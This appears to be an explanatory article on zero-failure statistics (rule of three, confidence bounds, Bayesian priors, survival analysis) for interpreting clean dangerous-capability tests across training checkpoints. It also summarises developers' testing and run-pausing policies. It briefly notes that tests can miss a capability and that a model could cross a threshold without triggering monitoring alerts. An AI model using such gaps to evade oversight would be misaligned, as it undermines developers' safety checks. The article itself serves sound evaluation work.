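# Zero-failure statistics for training runs in which no checkpoint has shown a dangerous capability

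## What does a clean record of checkpoint tests tell us directly?

Zero-failure statistics is a set of methods for estimating how often something fails when nobody has yet seen it fail. Reliability engineers use it when a batch of parts passes every test, and medical researchers use it when a drug trial ends without a case of some serious side effect. The true failure rate may be zero or merely small, and the methods estimate how large it could still be. Developers of advanced AI models now produce similar records by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and repeating the tests as the model grows more capable. As long as every test comes back negative, they have a record without failures and must decide how much to infer from it.

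### Training runs, checkpoints and thresholds

A training run produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, in many small steps until the model predicts text well or succeeds at the tasks its developers set. Developers can measure the amount of training in steps, tokens (the word fragments the model has processed) or compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). During the run, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that testers can examine.

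A capability threshold is the level of performance at which a developer or an outside evaluator counts a capability as dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as a level, set in advance, that signals both a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

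Onset is the point in a training run when the model first reaches the capability threshold. A clean test finds the model below the threshold, and a clean record is an unbroken series of clean tests. Exposure is the amount of training over which onset could have occurred but nobody observed it. The clock is the unit used to measure exposure.

### One run and twenty clean tests

Suppose a developer trains a single model from 10^20 operations to about 1.05 × 10^26, which is twenty doublings of compute (2^20 ≈ 1.05 million), and tests a checkpoint after each doubling. All twenty tests are clean. We measure training progress in doublings, counting from zero at 10^20 operations, where the model is still far too weak to be dangerous.

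| Test (= exposure in doublings) | Compute at the test | Share of the run's compute since the previous test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.05% |
| 15 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.6% |
| 19 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 25% |
| 20 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 50% |

The tests are evenly spaced if we measure training in doublings, but very unevenly spaced if we measure it in operations. The first ten tests cover about a thousandth of the run's operations, and half of them happen between the last two tests. Both measures are valid, but a rate that is constant per doubling can't also be constant per operation.

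The example makes three simplifying assumptions. First, until the section on missed capabilities, it treats the tests as perfect, meaning that a test comes back clean exactly when the model is below the threshold. Real tests can miss a capability that is present. Second, the model keeps any capability it acquires. Otherwise, it could cross the threshold after the twelfth test and drop back before the thirteenth without anyone finding out. Third, the developer chose the length of twenty doublings before the run began, so the stopping point gives no evidence of how near onset was.

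### Censored observations

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death, the breakdown of a machine or, here, onset. Its distinctive difficulty is censoring, where the observer does not learn the exact time of the event. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, illustrate it with six subjects followed for twelve months. Two have the event during the study, two reach the end without it, and two withdraw or drop out of contact. For the last four, the researchers know only a time up to which the event had not happened.

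Such observations are right-censored, meaning the true time is later than the last observation. In the usual notation, T is the time of the event and C is the time when observation stops. The researcher sees only the smaller of the two, y = min(T, C), and a marker δ that equals 1 if the event came first and 0 if observation ended first. It would be a mistake to drop the censored cases, which would leave only the subjects with early events, or to record C as the event time.

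In interval censoring, by contrast, the observer knows that the event happened between two times but cannot say when. A series of tests produces this kind of observation as soon as one test comes back positive. If the twelfth test in the example had been clean and the thirteenth had found the capability, onset would lie somewhere between 4.1 × 10^23 and 8.2 × 10^23 operations. (If the very first test had found it, the observation would be left-censored: onset came at some unknown point before the test.)

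The actual record in the example is a single right-censored observation, with y = 20 and δ = 0. From it we learn only that T > 20. The first clean test establishes that T > 1, the second that T > 2, and so on, and the last inequality implies all the earlier ones. So a developer who had skipped the first nineteen tests and run only the twentieth would know just as much about T.

The earlier tests were still useful, because if onset had occurred, they would have detected it sooner and placed it within a shorter interval. When every test is clean, though, testing more often adds nothing to the inequality.

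Exposure therefore also stops at the last test, even if training has continued since. If the developer continues training to 1.8 × 10^26 operations without testing again, the run has completed more than three quarters of another doubling, but the record still supports only T > 20.

### The survival function and the hazard rate

To get from this inequality to a probability, one needs some description of when onset tends to happen. The survival function gives the probability that onset has not occurred by exposure t:

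S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The survival probability starts at 1 and can only fall. In medicine, it can be read as the share of patients still free of the event at time t. A single training run has no such population, so the probability has to refer either to comparable runs the developer might have carried out, with other data or other random starting values, or to a reasonable person's degree of belief about this run.

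The hazard rate describes the same thing locally. It is the chance of onset per unit of exposure, given that onset has not yet occurred:

h(t) = lim Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero

As Wang and colleagues stress, this is a rate and not a probability. It can take any value from zero upwards, and it can rise, fall or do both in turn. Adding it up over the exposure from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), the area under the hazard curve, and the two descriptions are linked by

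S(t) = exp(−H(t))

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the area under it is λt and the survival function is exp(−λt). With λ = 0.05 per doubling, the chance of onset within any one doubling, given no earlier onset, is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%. The hazard can also change over time. *NeuralSurv* (Monod, Micheli and Bhatt, 2025) combines survival analysis with neural networks and starts from a baseline hazard of the form φt^(ρ−1), which falls over time when ρ is below 1, is constant when ρ equals 1 and rises when ρ is above 1.

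The same framework shows how a clean record enters a calculation. When the observer has seen the event, the likelihood (the probability that a given hazard curve assigns to the data) has two factors: the hazard rate at the moment of the event, and the probability of having got that far without it. When the observation is right-censored, only the second factor remains. For the running example that factor is

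S(20) = exp(−H(20))

The record is therefore evidence only about the total area under the hazard curve up to 20, because curves with the same area make the record equally probable, whatever their shapes.

### Two questions that a clean record raises

A developer who is about to release the latest checkpoint, or store it under ordinary security, needs to know whether it already has the dangerous capability. If the tests are perfect and twenty checkpoints in a row have tested clean, the twentieth test alone shows that the latest checkpoint does not have it. This takes no statistics, and the nineteen earlier results do not make the answer more certain. The question is difficult only when a test can miss a capability that the checkpoint has.

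The other question is how likely onset is in the next stretch of training, and it matters to a developer who is deciding whether to continue the run. Perfect tests do not settle it. For a further stretch of length s after a clean record up to u, the probability is

Pr(T ≤ u + s | T > u) = 1 − S(u + s)/S(u) = 1 − exp(−[H(u + s) − H(u)])

Everything on the right-hand side depends on the hazard rate between u and u + s, which is exactly where nobody has looked yet.

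Two hazard curves can make a clean record equally likely yet imply different risks for the next doubling. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 per doubling throughout. The area under the hazard curve up to 20 doublings is then 1, and the chance of twenty clean tests is exp(−1), or about 37%. Now suppose the rate is zero for the first fifteen doublings, because the model is too weak for onset to be possible, and 0.2 per doubling after that. The area and the chance of a clean record are the same as before, so the record is not evidence for either curve over the other. But if the same rates continue, the chance of onset in the twenty-first doubling is 4.9% on the first curve and 18% on the second. Choosing between those figures requires information from outside the record.

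### How developers space their tests

The spacing of tests depends on company policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early edition found that companies typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The details vary and have changed quickly.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, set an explicit interval between comprehensive assessments. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one, which meant that it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations. A model met this condition if its performance on the relevant tasks had improved as much as it would have with four times the baseline model's training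 compute. The second was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The company measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric.

A factor of four is two doublings, so a developer who applied the first condition to the running example would test ten times instead of twenty. The match is loose because the last model tested may have come from a different run. The policy also allowed time, ideally about a month, to finish the tests and reach a decision. A run that continues during that time moves past the checkpoint being tested.

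The assessment required testers to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the dangerous skills, even with the fine-tuning, software tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Testers also had to forecast how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them enough to support judgements about risk. The first version of the policy, from 2023, had relied on a fixed sixfold safety buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. In the same revision, it lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test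 frequently rather than thoroughly.

A footnote in the 2025 version let the responsible officer limit further training to less than the usual factor of four when a model came out just below a threshold, until stronger safeguards were in place. This is a sensible precaution, but it complicates the statistics. Standard survival methods, including that of Monod and colleagues, assume that when observation stops is unrelated to when the event occurs, after accounting for the known features of each case. Stopping a run because onset looks close violates this assumption, and pooling many such runs as ordinary right-censored observations would underestimate the hazard rate.

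Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and version 3.4, of July 2026, sets no testing interval in units of compute. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, and any internally deployed ones whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those two kinds. The schedule therefore depends on calendar time, deployment and the company's judgement. Growth in compute does not by itself trigger a report in the middle of a training run, so the number of compute doublings between reports depends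 on how fast the company trains.

OpenAI has put more weight on what happens during a run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines dated 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching those industries' rigour would be hard.

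A Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the arrangements in more detail. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. During training, monitoring systems check for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case. 卜 mentions no fixed interval between capability tests.

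Continuous monitoring of this sort comes closer than periodic testing to recording the exact time of an event, but the event it records is an action by the model rather than the crossing of a capability threshold. A model could in principle cross that threshold without doing anything that would set off an alert.

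## How low a failure rate can a run of clean independent tests support?

The basic zero-failure methods apply to independent trials that all have the same chance p of failing. Checkpoints of one training run don't meet these conditions, for reasons explained later. So suppose for now that the developer trains twenty models from scratch, using the same recipe but different random starting values, and tests each model once at the end. A model counts as a failure if it has reached the capability threshold. If all twenty tests are clean, how large could p still be?

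### The exact bound

One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all come out clean with probability

Pr(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

Twenty clean tests in a row are strong evidence against a high failure rate p, but almost no evidence against a very low one. The chance of twenty clean tests is less than one in a million if p is 0.5, 1.2% if p is 0.2, 12% if p is 0.1, and 82% if p is 0.01.

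The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has dropped to exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so the bound is 1 − 0.861 = 0.139. Twenty clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in seven.

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, obtains the formula as a special case of the bounds that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 for any number of failures. The method is to reject each value of p under which a record this good would have a probability of 5% or less. After twenty clean trials, this means rejecting every value from 0.139 up.

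### The rule of three

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For twenty trials, the rule gives 0.15.

Louis published a note on the zero-failure case in 1981, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits that article's main example. In this example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule puts the upper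 bound at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also cause no serious reactions in a group of 167 patients about 78% of the time. To bring the bound down to the old agent's risk, the researchers would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some reported no deaths or complications. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Given such bounds, Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single study.

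The rule of three (3/n) always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula, and the gap is widest in small samples. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), a pair of letters about the article by Winkler and colleagues, reports that the excess is at least 20% for fewer than nine trials, 7.8% for twenty, and still above 2% for eighty. Jovanovic and Levy (1997) examined the rule's validity in small samples and proposed alternatives, including 3/(n + 1), which they derived by a Bayesian route. Browne found by trial and error that 3/(n + 1.7) works even better.

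| Clean trials | Exact bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1) | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.448 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.273 | 0.256 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.143 | 0.138 |
| 50 | 0.0582 | 0.0600 | 0.0588 | 0.0580 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0300 | 0.0297 | 0.0295 |

Leaving out the last approximation also improves the rule. The bound becomes 1 − exp(−3/n), which is 0.139 for twenty trials. Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023), in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, show that this form performs better than 3/n for every sample size below 1,054.

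The exact formula requires only a calculator, but it is easy to misremember. Browne's letter gave it with 0.95 instead of 0.05, a mistake Winkler pointed out in a published reply. For twenty trials, the wrong version gives 0.26% rather than 13.9%.

### Other confidence levels and the number of trials needed

Nothing in the derivation depends on the figure of 5%. For a confidence level c, the exact bound is 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), and the multiplier that replaces 3 in the rule is −ln(1 − c). Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials needed to bring the bound down to a target p:

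n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Confidence level | Multiplier | Bound after 20 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 5% bound | Clean trials needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3.4% | 14 | 69 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 10.9% | 45 | 230 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 13.9% | 59 | 299 |
| 97.5% | 3.69 | 16.8% | 72 | 368 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 20.6% | 90 | 459 |

Halving the bound takes about twice as many trials. By the rule of three, a bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials with no failures. Scholz remarks that one then has to "hope for the best", because after a single failure, 3,000 trials would no longer support that bound.

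Engineers plan tests this way to show that a product meets a required reliability. ReliaSoft's *Using the Cumulative Binomial Equation for Reliability Demonstration Test Design* describes the version that allows no failures. Even a good product can easily fail such a test. If the requirement is a failure rate below 5% and the true rate is 1%, the chance that all 59 trials come out clean is only 55%.

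The table includes a row for 97.5% because statistical software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and can't be wrong, so the interval has 97.5% confidence. Breitung and Maes (2015) criticise the Clopper–Pearson interval for this in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, and GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* warns users of the company's own program about it. Two analysts can therefore report upper limits of 13.9% and 16.8% for the same twenty clean trials, both labelled "95%".

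### Counting exposure instead of trials

Often there are no separate trials, only a stretch of exposure in which nothing went wrong. Setting the survival function for a constant hazard rate, exp(−λt), equal to 0.05 gives the bound

λ = 2.996/t ≈ 3.00/t

Over twenty doublings of compute, 3/n gives a hazard rate of 0.15 per doubling. This means a 13.9% chance of failure within one doubling, since 1 − exp(−0.15) = 0.139. Apart from rounding 2.996 to 3, the formula is exact for a rate per unit of exposure, but it is only an approximation for a probability per trial.

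With several units on test, the chance that none of them fails is the product of their separate chances:

exp(−λt₁) × exp(−λt₂) × … = exp(−λ(t₁ + t₂ + …))

The bound depends only on the sum of the times, which reliability engineers call the total time on test. One machine that runs for 300 hours without failing gives the same bound, 0.01 failures per hour, as 300 machines that each run for one hour without failing.

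ReliaSoft's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* works through a test of 70 fans that each ran for 200 hours without a failure, for a total of 14,000 hours. Its formula uses the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is 5.99, or twice 3.00. At 95% confidence, the hazard rate is therefore at most 0.00021 per hour, and the average life of a fan is at least 4,670 hours. Since no fan ran for more than 200 hours, the other 4,470 come entirely from the assumption that an old fan is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

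Without that assumption, one long test is no longer equivalent to many short ones. If the hazard rate varies with age, one machine survives 300 hours with probability exp(−H(300)), where H is the cumulative hazard, while 300 machines all survive an hour each with probability exp(−300 × H(1)). For the probabilities to agree however the hours are divided, H must grow in proportion to time, which means the hazard rate is constant.

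Testing 300 machines for an hour each can support very different conclusions from testing one machine for 300 hours. If the machines fail only by wearing out, and wear begins after 100 hours, the short tests provide no information about wear, whereas the long test covers 200 hours of the dangerous period. If all the risk instead comes from manufacturing defects that show up within the first hour, the short tests limit the share of defective machines to about 1%, while the long test counts as one trial and gives an upper bound of 95%. As with wear, if onset becomes more likely as models grow, twenty training runs that each stopped after one doubling could not substitute for one run of twenty doublings.

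### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound. Whatever the true failure rate, an upper bound calculated from n trials will be above it at least 95% of the time. If the true rate is 0.2 and n is 20, the bound is too low only when all 20 trials are clean, which happens 1.2% of the time. If the true rate is 0.05, the bound is never too low, because the smallest possible bound from 20 trials is 0.139.

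The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that the failure rate is below 0.139 given a clean record. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 training recipes have a failure rate of 0.2 and the other ten have a rate of 0.01. If a developer tries each recipe twenty times, about eleven of the bad recipes and eight of the good ones will produce a clean record. The bound is too low for only about eleven of the 1,000 recipes, fewer than the 50 that a 95% procedure allows. But among the recipes with a clean record, 58% have a failure rate above the bound. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires a prior distribution, which in this example is how common good and bad recipes were before testing.

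The confidence level also depends on how the tester decides when to stop. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* reports a simulated production line on which a tester counts n good products before the first defect and then calculates 3/n. The bound was at least as high as the true defect rate about 95% of the time. When the tester stopped halfway to the first defect, the figure rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%. A tester who had seen 1,000 good products would calculate the same bound, 0.3%, in both cases. (No real tester could stop exactly halfway, of course, without knowing when the first defect was coming.)

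In *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, Quigley and Revie (2011) object to using confidence bounds as a special method for records without failures. If an analyst calculates the bound only when there have been no failures, its value for a given number of trials is known before the test begins. For twenty trials, the 95% upper bound is always 0.139. The true rate is either below that figure or not, and repeating the test cannot produce a varying set of bounds of which 95% are right. They conclude that the meaning of the bound is then questionable. This is a good objection to reading the 95% as a long-run success rate, and it applies to developers who use these formulas only after a clean record.

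Eddings, in one of the 2002 letters, points out a more modest reading that still holds. The failure rates within the exact bound are those under which the observed record is at least one twentieth as probable as it is under the best-fitting rate, which here is zero. This reading does not depend on imagined repetitions of the trials, and it is the best way to understand the 95% upper bounds in the rest of this discussion. If the failure rate were above 0.139, twenty clean trials would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring.

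### A bound is not an estimate

Since the bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record, the true rate may be far lower. The simplest estimate, failures divided by trials, is zero, which is hard to accept for something that could clearly happen. Breitung and Maes mention a Canadian broadcast in which someone called a set of gas pipeline joints absolutely safe because none had ever failed. Analysts have proposed several estimates between zero and the bound. One assumes that the next trial will fail, which gives 1/(n + 1) after n clean trials, or 4.8% after twenty. Scholz calculates that this figure, treated as an upper bound, would have a confidence level of only about 63%. Quigley and Revie derive an estimate of roughly 1/(2.5n), or 2% after twenty trials.

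Using the upper bound as an estimate can do harm, even when the aim is to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using this conservatively high rate in the calculation gives the baby less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, which could wrongly reassure the parents. A rate of zero would make the disorder certain.

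Adding several bounds together also overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%. If the developer had tested all twenty models for five dangerous capabilities and found none, adding five bounds of 13.9% would put the risk of at least one capability at 70%. It is better to count a model as a failure if it has any of the five. There are still no failures in twenty trials, so the bound on the risk of at least one capability is 13.9%.

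The true failure rate could plausibly be as high as the bound. In *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule of three by saying that after no events among n patients, it would be quite possible to see three among another n.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The figure of 0.139 for twenty clean tests depends on four assumptions.

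- The trials are independent. Multiplying the chances of the separate trials is legitimate only if, at a given failure rate, the result of one trial does not change the chances in another.
- Every trial has the same chance of failure. If the chances differ, the formula still limits their average, but the average can hide a great deal. Nineteen trials that cannot fail, followed by one that fails 95% of the time, have a 5% chance of a clean record and an average failure rate of only 4.75%.
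- The tests detect every failure. Otherwise the record limits only the rate of failures that the tests would have caught.
- The trials come from the conditions that the claim is about. Scholz describes the failure rate as a risk in "future operations under the same set of conditions". Twenty clean models trained with one recipe at one scale support a bound for the next model of that kind, and extending it to a larger model or a different recipe takes a separate argument.

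## What does a prior distribution add when no failure has been observed?

An analyst needs a prior distribution, as in the example of the 1,000 training recipes, to say how probable each failure rate is after a clean record. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way to handle zero counts within classical statistics and concluded that the problem needs Bayesian methods. When nothing has failed, however, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

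### Updating a failure probability

Take again the twenty models trained from scratch, each with the same chance p of reaching the capability threshold. A convenient prior for p is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The two positive numbers a and b set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, so multiplying the two gives

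p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

After n trials without a failure, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + n), which has mean a/(a + b + n). Statisticians call a prior conjugate when its updated form belongs to the same family, as here. One can think of a and b as the numbers of failures and successes in earlier trials. A developer who starts with Beta(1, 9) expects one model in ten to fail. After twenty clean trials, the developer has Beta(1, 29) and expects one in thirty to fail.

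The posterior mean is also the probability that the next trial fails. Given the prior and the record, p has a 95% probability of being below the 95% credible bound, an interpretation that the classical bound does not allow.

### Three default priors after twenty clean trials

Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the calculation use a default prior. Three common defaults for a probability p are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of p equally likely; the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½); and Beta(0, 0).

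| Prior | Posterior after 20 clean trials | Mean | Median | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 21) | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.133 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(½, 20½) | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.090 |
| Beta(0, 0) | Not a proper distribution | – | – | – |

Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^(n+1). For n = 20, setting this to 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133, the classical bound for twenty-one trials. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that among common default priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three.

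Beta(0, 0) fails because its density after the update is proportional to (1 − p)^19/p, which grows so fast near zero that the area under it is infinite and cannot be rescaled to one. One failure in the twenty trials would instead give Beta(1, 19), a valid distribution with a mean of 0.05.

Winkler and colleagues approached Beta(0, 0) through priors of the form Beta(a, a), letting a shrink from one towards zero. After twenty clean trials, the credible bound ranged from 0.133 to almost zero, depending on a. They concluded that an analysis is not objective if reasonable defaults disagree this much. They also pointed out that all these priors are symmetric, so half of the probability lies above p = 0.5. Few people who test a new drug or train a small model think a failure rate that high is as likely as not.

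### Laplace's rule of succession

The uniform prior leads to one of the oldest formulas in statistics, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After n clean trials, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that the next trial is clean is the average of 1 − p over this distribution:

∫ (1 − p) × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

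The chance that the next trial fails is therefore 1/(n + 2), or 1/22 after twenty clean trials. With r failures in n trials, the same method gives (r + 1)/(n + 2), as if the analyst had seen one extra failure and one extra success.

Laplace applied the rule to sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million days, the rule puts the odds of its rising tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds would be far higher for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits someone who knows only that both outcomes are possible, and people who train AI models usually know more.

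### Where the Jeffreys prior comes from

Two analysts who both claim to know nothing about the risk can reach different estimates, depending on which quantity they treat as equally likely to take any value. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only if it acquires two skills, independently and each with probability q, so that p = q². If an analyst treats every value of q as equally likely, the prior for p is Beta(½, 1), and the posterior mean after twenty clean trials is 0.023. Treating every value of p as equally likely gives 0.045 from the same trials.

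The Jeffreys prior avoids this because it is derived from the statistical model. Its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how well the data are expected to distinguish nearby values of the parameter. For n trials with failure probability p, the Fisher information is n/(p(1 − p)). Its square root is proportional to p^(−½)(1 − p)^(−½), which is the Beta(½, ½) density up to a constant. Starting from q instead of p leads to the same conclusions.

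In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, Atwood (1994) explains the Jeffreys prior through measurement error. An observed failure rate has a smaller random error when the true rate is near zero or one than when it is near a half. If the scale is stretched near both ends until the error is about the same everywhere, a uniform prior on the stretched scale becomes the Jeffreys prior on the original scale. The Jeffreys prior therefore has a high density near zero. Before any trial, the probability that the true rate is below 1% is 6.4% under the Jeffreys prior and 1% under the uniform prior. After twenty trials without a failure, these probabilities are 48% and 19%.

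### Default priors for a hazard rate

When the record consists of exposure rather than separate trials, the usual conjugate prior for the hazard rate λ is the Gamma distribution, with density proportional to

λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ)

and mean a/b. Here a plays the part of remembered failures and b of remembered exposure. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of a clean exposure t is exp(−λt). Multiplying by it changes exp(−bλ) to exp(−(b + t)λ), so Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a, b + t), with mean a/(b + t).

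This kind of simple update is valid for a test without failures whenever a and b are positive, because the factor exp(−λt) is exactly the likelihood of a right-censored observation. Harman (2017), in *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data*, a guide for US defence testers, mistakenly warns that the update does not work for such a test because the observation is censored.

The default prior again depends on how events are counted. If an analyst counts events that can recur over a fixed exposure t, the count follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period). The Fisher information for the event rate λ is t/λ, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−½). This is Gamma(½, 0), which Atwood describes as "half an event in no time". If no events occur during exposure t, the posterior is Gamma(½, t), with a mean of 0.5/t and a 95%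 upper credible bound of 1.92/t.

If the analyst instead watches every unit until it fails, the Fisher information per unit is 1/λ² and the Jeffreys prior is 1/λ, or Gamma(0, 0). With no failures, the posterior density is exp(−λt)/λ, and the area under it near zero is infinite, as with Beta(0, 0). This is to be expected, because the prior is derived from a plan under which a record without failures could never be the final result.

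Onset in a training run fits neither description. It can happen only once, and the run may end before it does. If the developer plans to stop at exposure c, the Fisher information is the chance of seeing onset by then, divided by λ²:

(1 − exp(−λc))/λ²

The Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, behaves like λ^(−½) when the hazard rate λ is small and like 1/λ when λ is large. The resulting posterior is proper, and it can be computed numerically for the single run of twenty doublings, assuming a constant hazard rate per doubling.

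| Prior | Mean hazard rate per doubling | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ, Gamma(1, 0) | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Jeffreys, recurring events, Gamma(½, 0) | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Jeffreys, single onset, planned stop at 20 doublings | 0.021 | 0.080 |
| Jeffreys, single onset, planned stop at 40, now halfway | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Jeffreys, no stop before onset, Gamma(0, 0) | – | – |

Two developers with identical clean records of twenty doublings would therefore report different hazard rates if one had planned to stop there and the other had planned to go on to forty. Many Bayesians find this objectionable, because the plan has no effect on what either developer has seen. But there is a practical argument for taking the plan into account. De Santis, Mortera and Nardi (2001), in *Jeffreys' Priors for Survival Models with Censored data*, derived priors that do so, and the resulting intervals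 contained the true value at a rate closer to the stated one. For the two developers, the plan changes the reported hazard rate by only about a tenth, far less than the choice between a flat and a Jeffreys prior does.

### Why more clean trials do not settle the matter

When there are no failures, the choice of default prior matters however many trials there are, whereas with most kinds of data it soon stops mattering. After n trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/(n + 2) and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/(n + 1). The first is 2(n + 1)/(n + 2) times the second, and this ratio approaches 2 as n grows.

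| Record | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 1.91 |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 1.99 |
| 0 failures in 2,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00025 | 2.00 |
| 1 failure in 20 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 1.27 |
| 5 failures in 20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 1.04 |

Both estimates fall as clean trials accumulate, but one remains about twice the other. The ratio between the credible bounds is smaller and settles at 1.56. A few failures bring the estimates much closer together than a hundred times as many clean trials would.

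Very low failure rates all make a clean record nearly certain. The chance of twenty clean trials is 98.0% if p is 0.001 and 99.8% if p is 0.0001. Among such small rates, the posterior therefore keeps nearly the same shape as the prior. With a longer record, this holds only for rates closer to zero. In the formula for the posterior mean, a/(a + b + n), the trials add to the denominator, but the numerator stays at the analyst's chosen value of a.

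All of this assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. An analyst with only default priors and no observed failures should therefore expect uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

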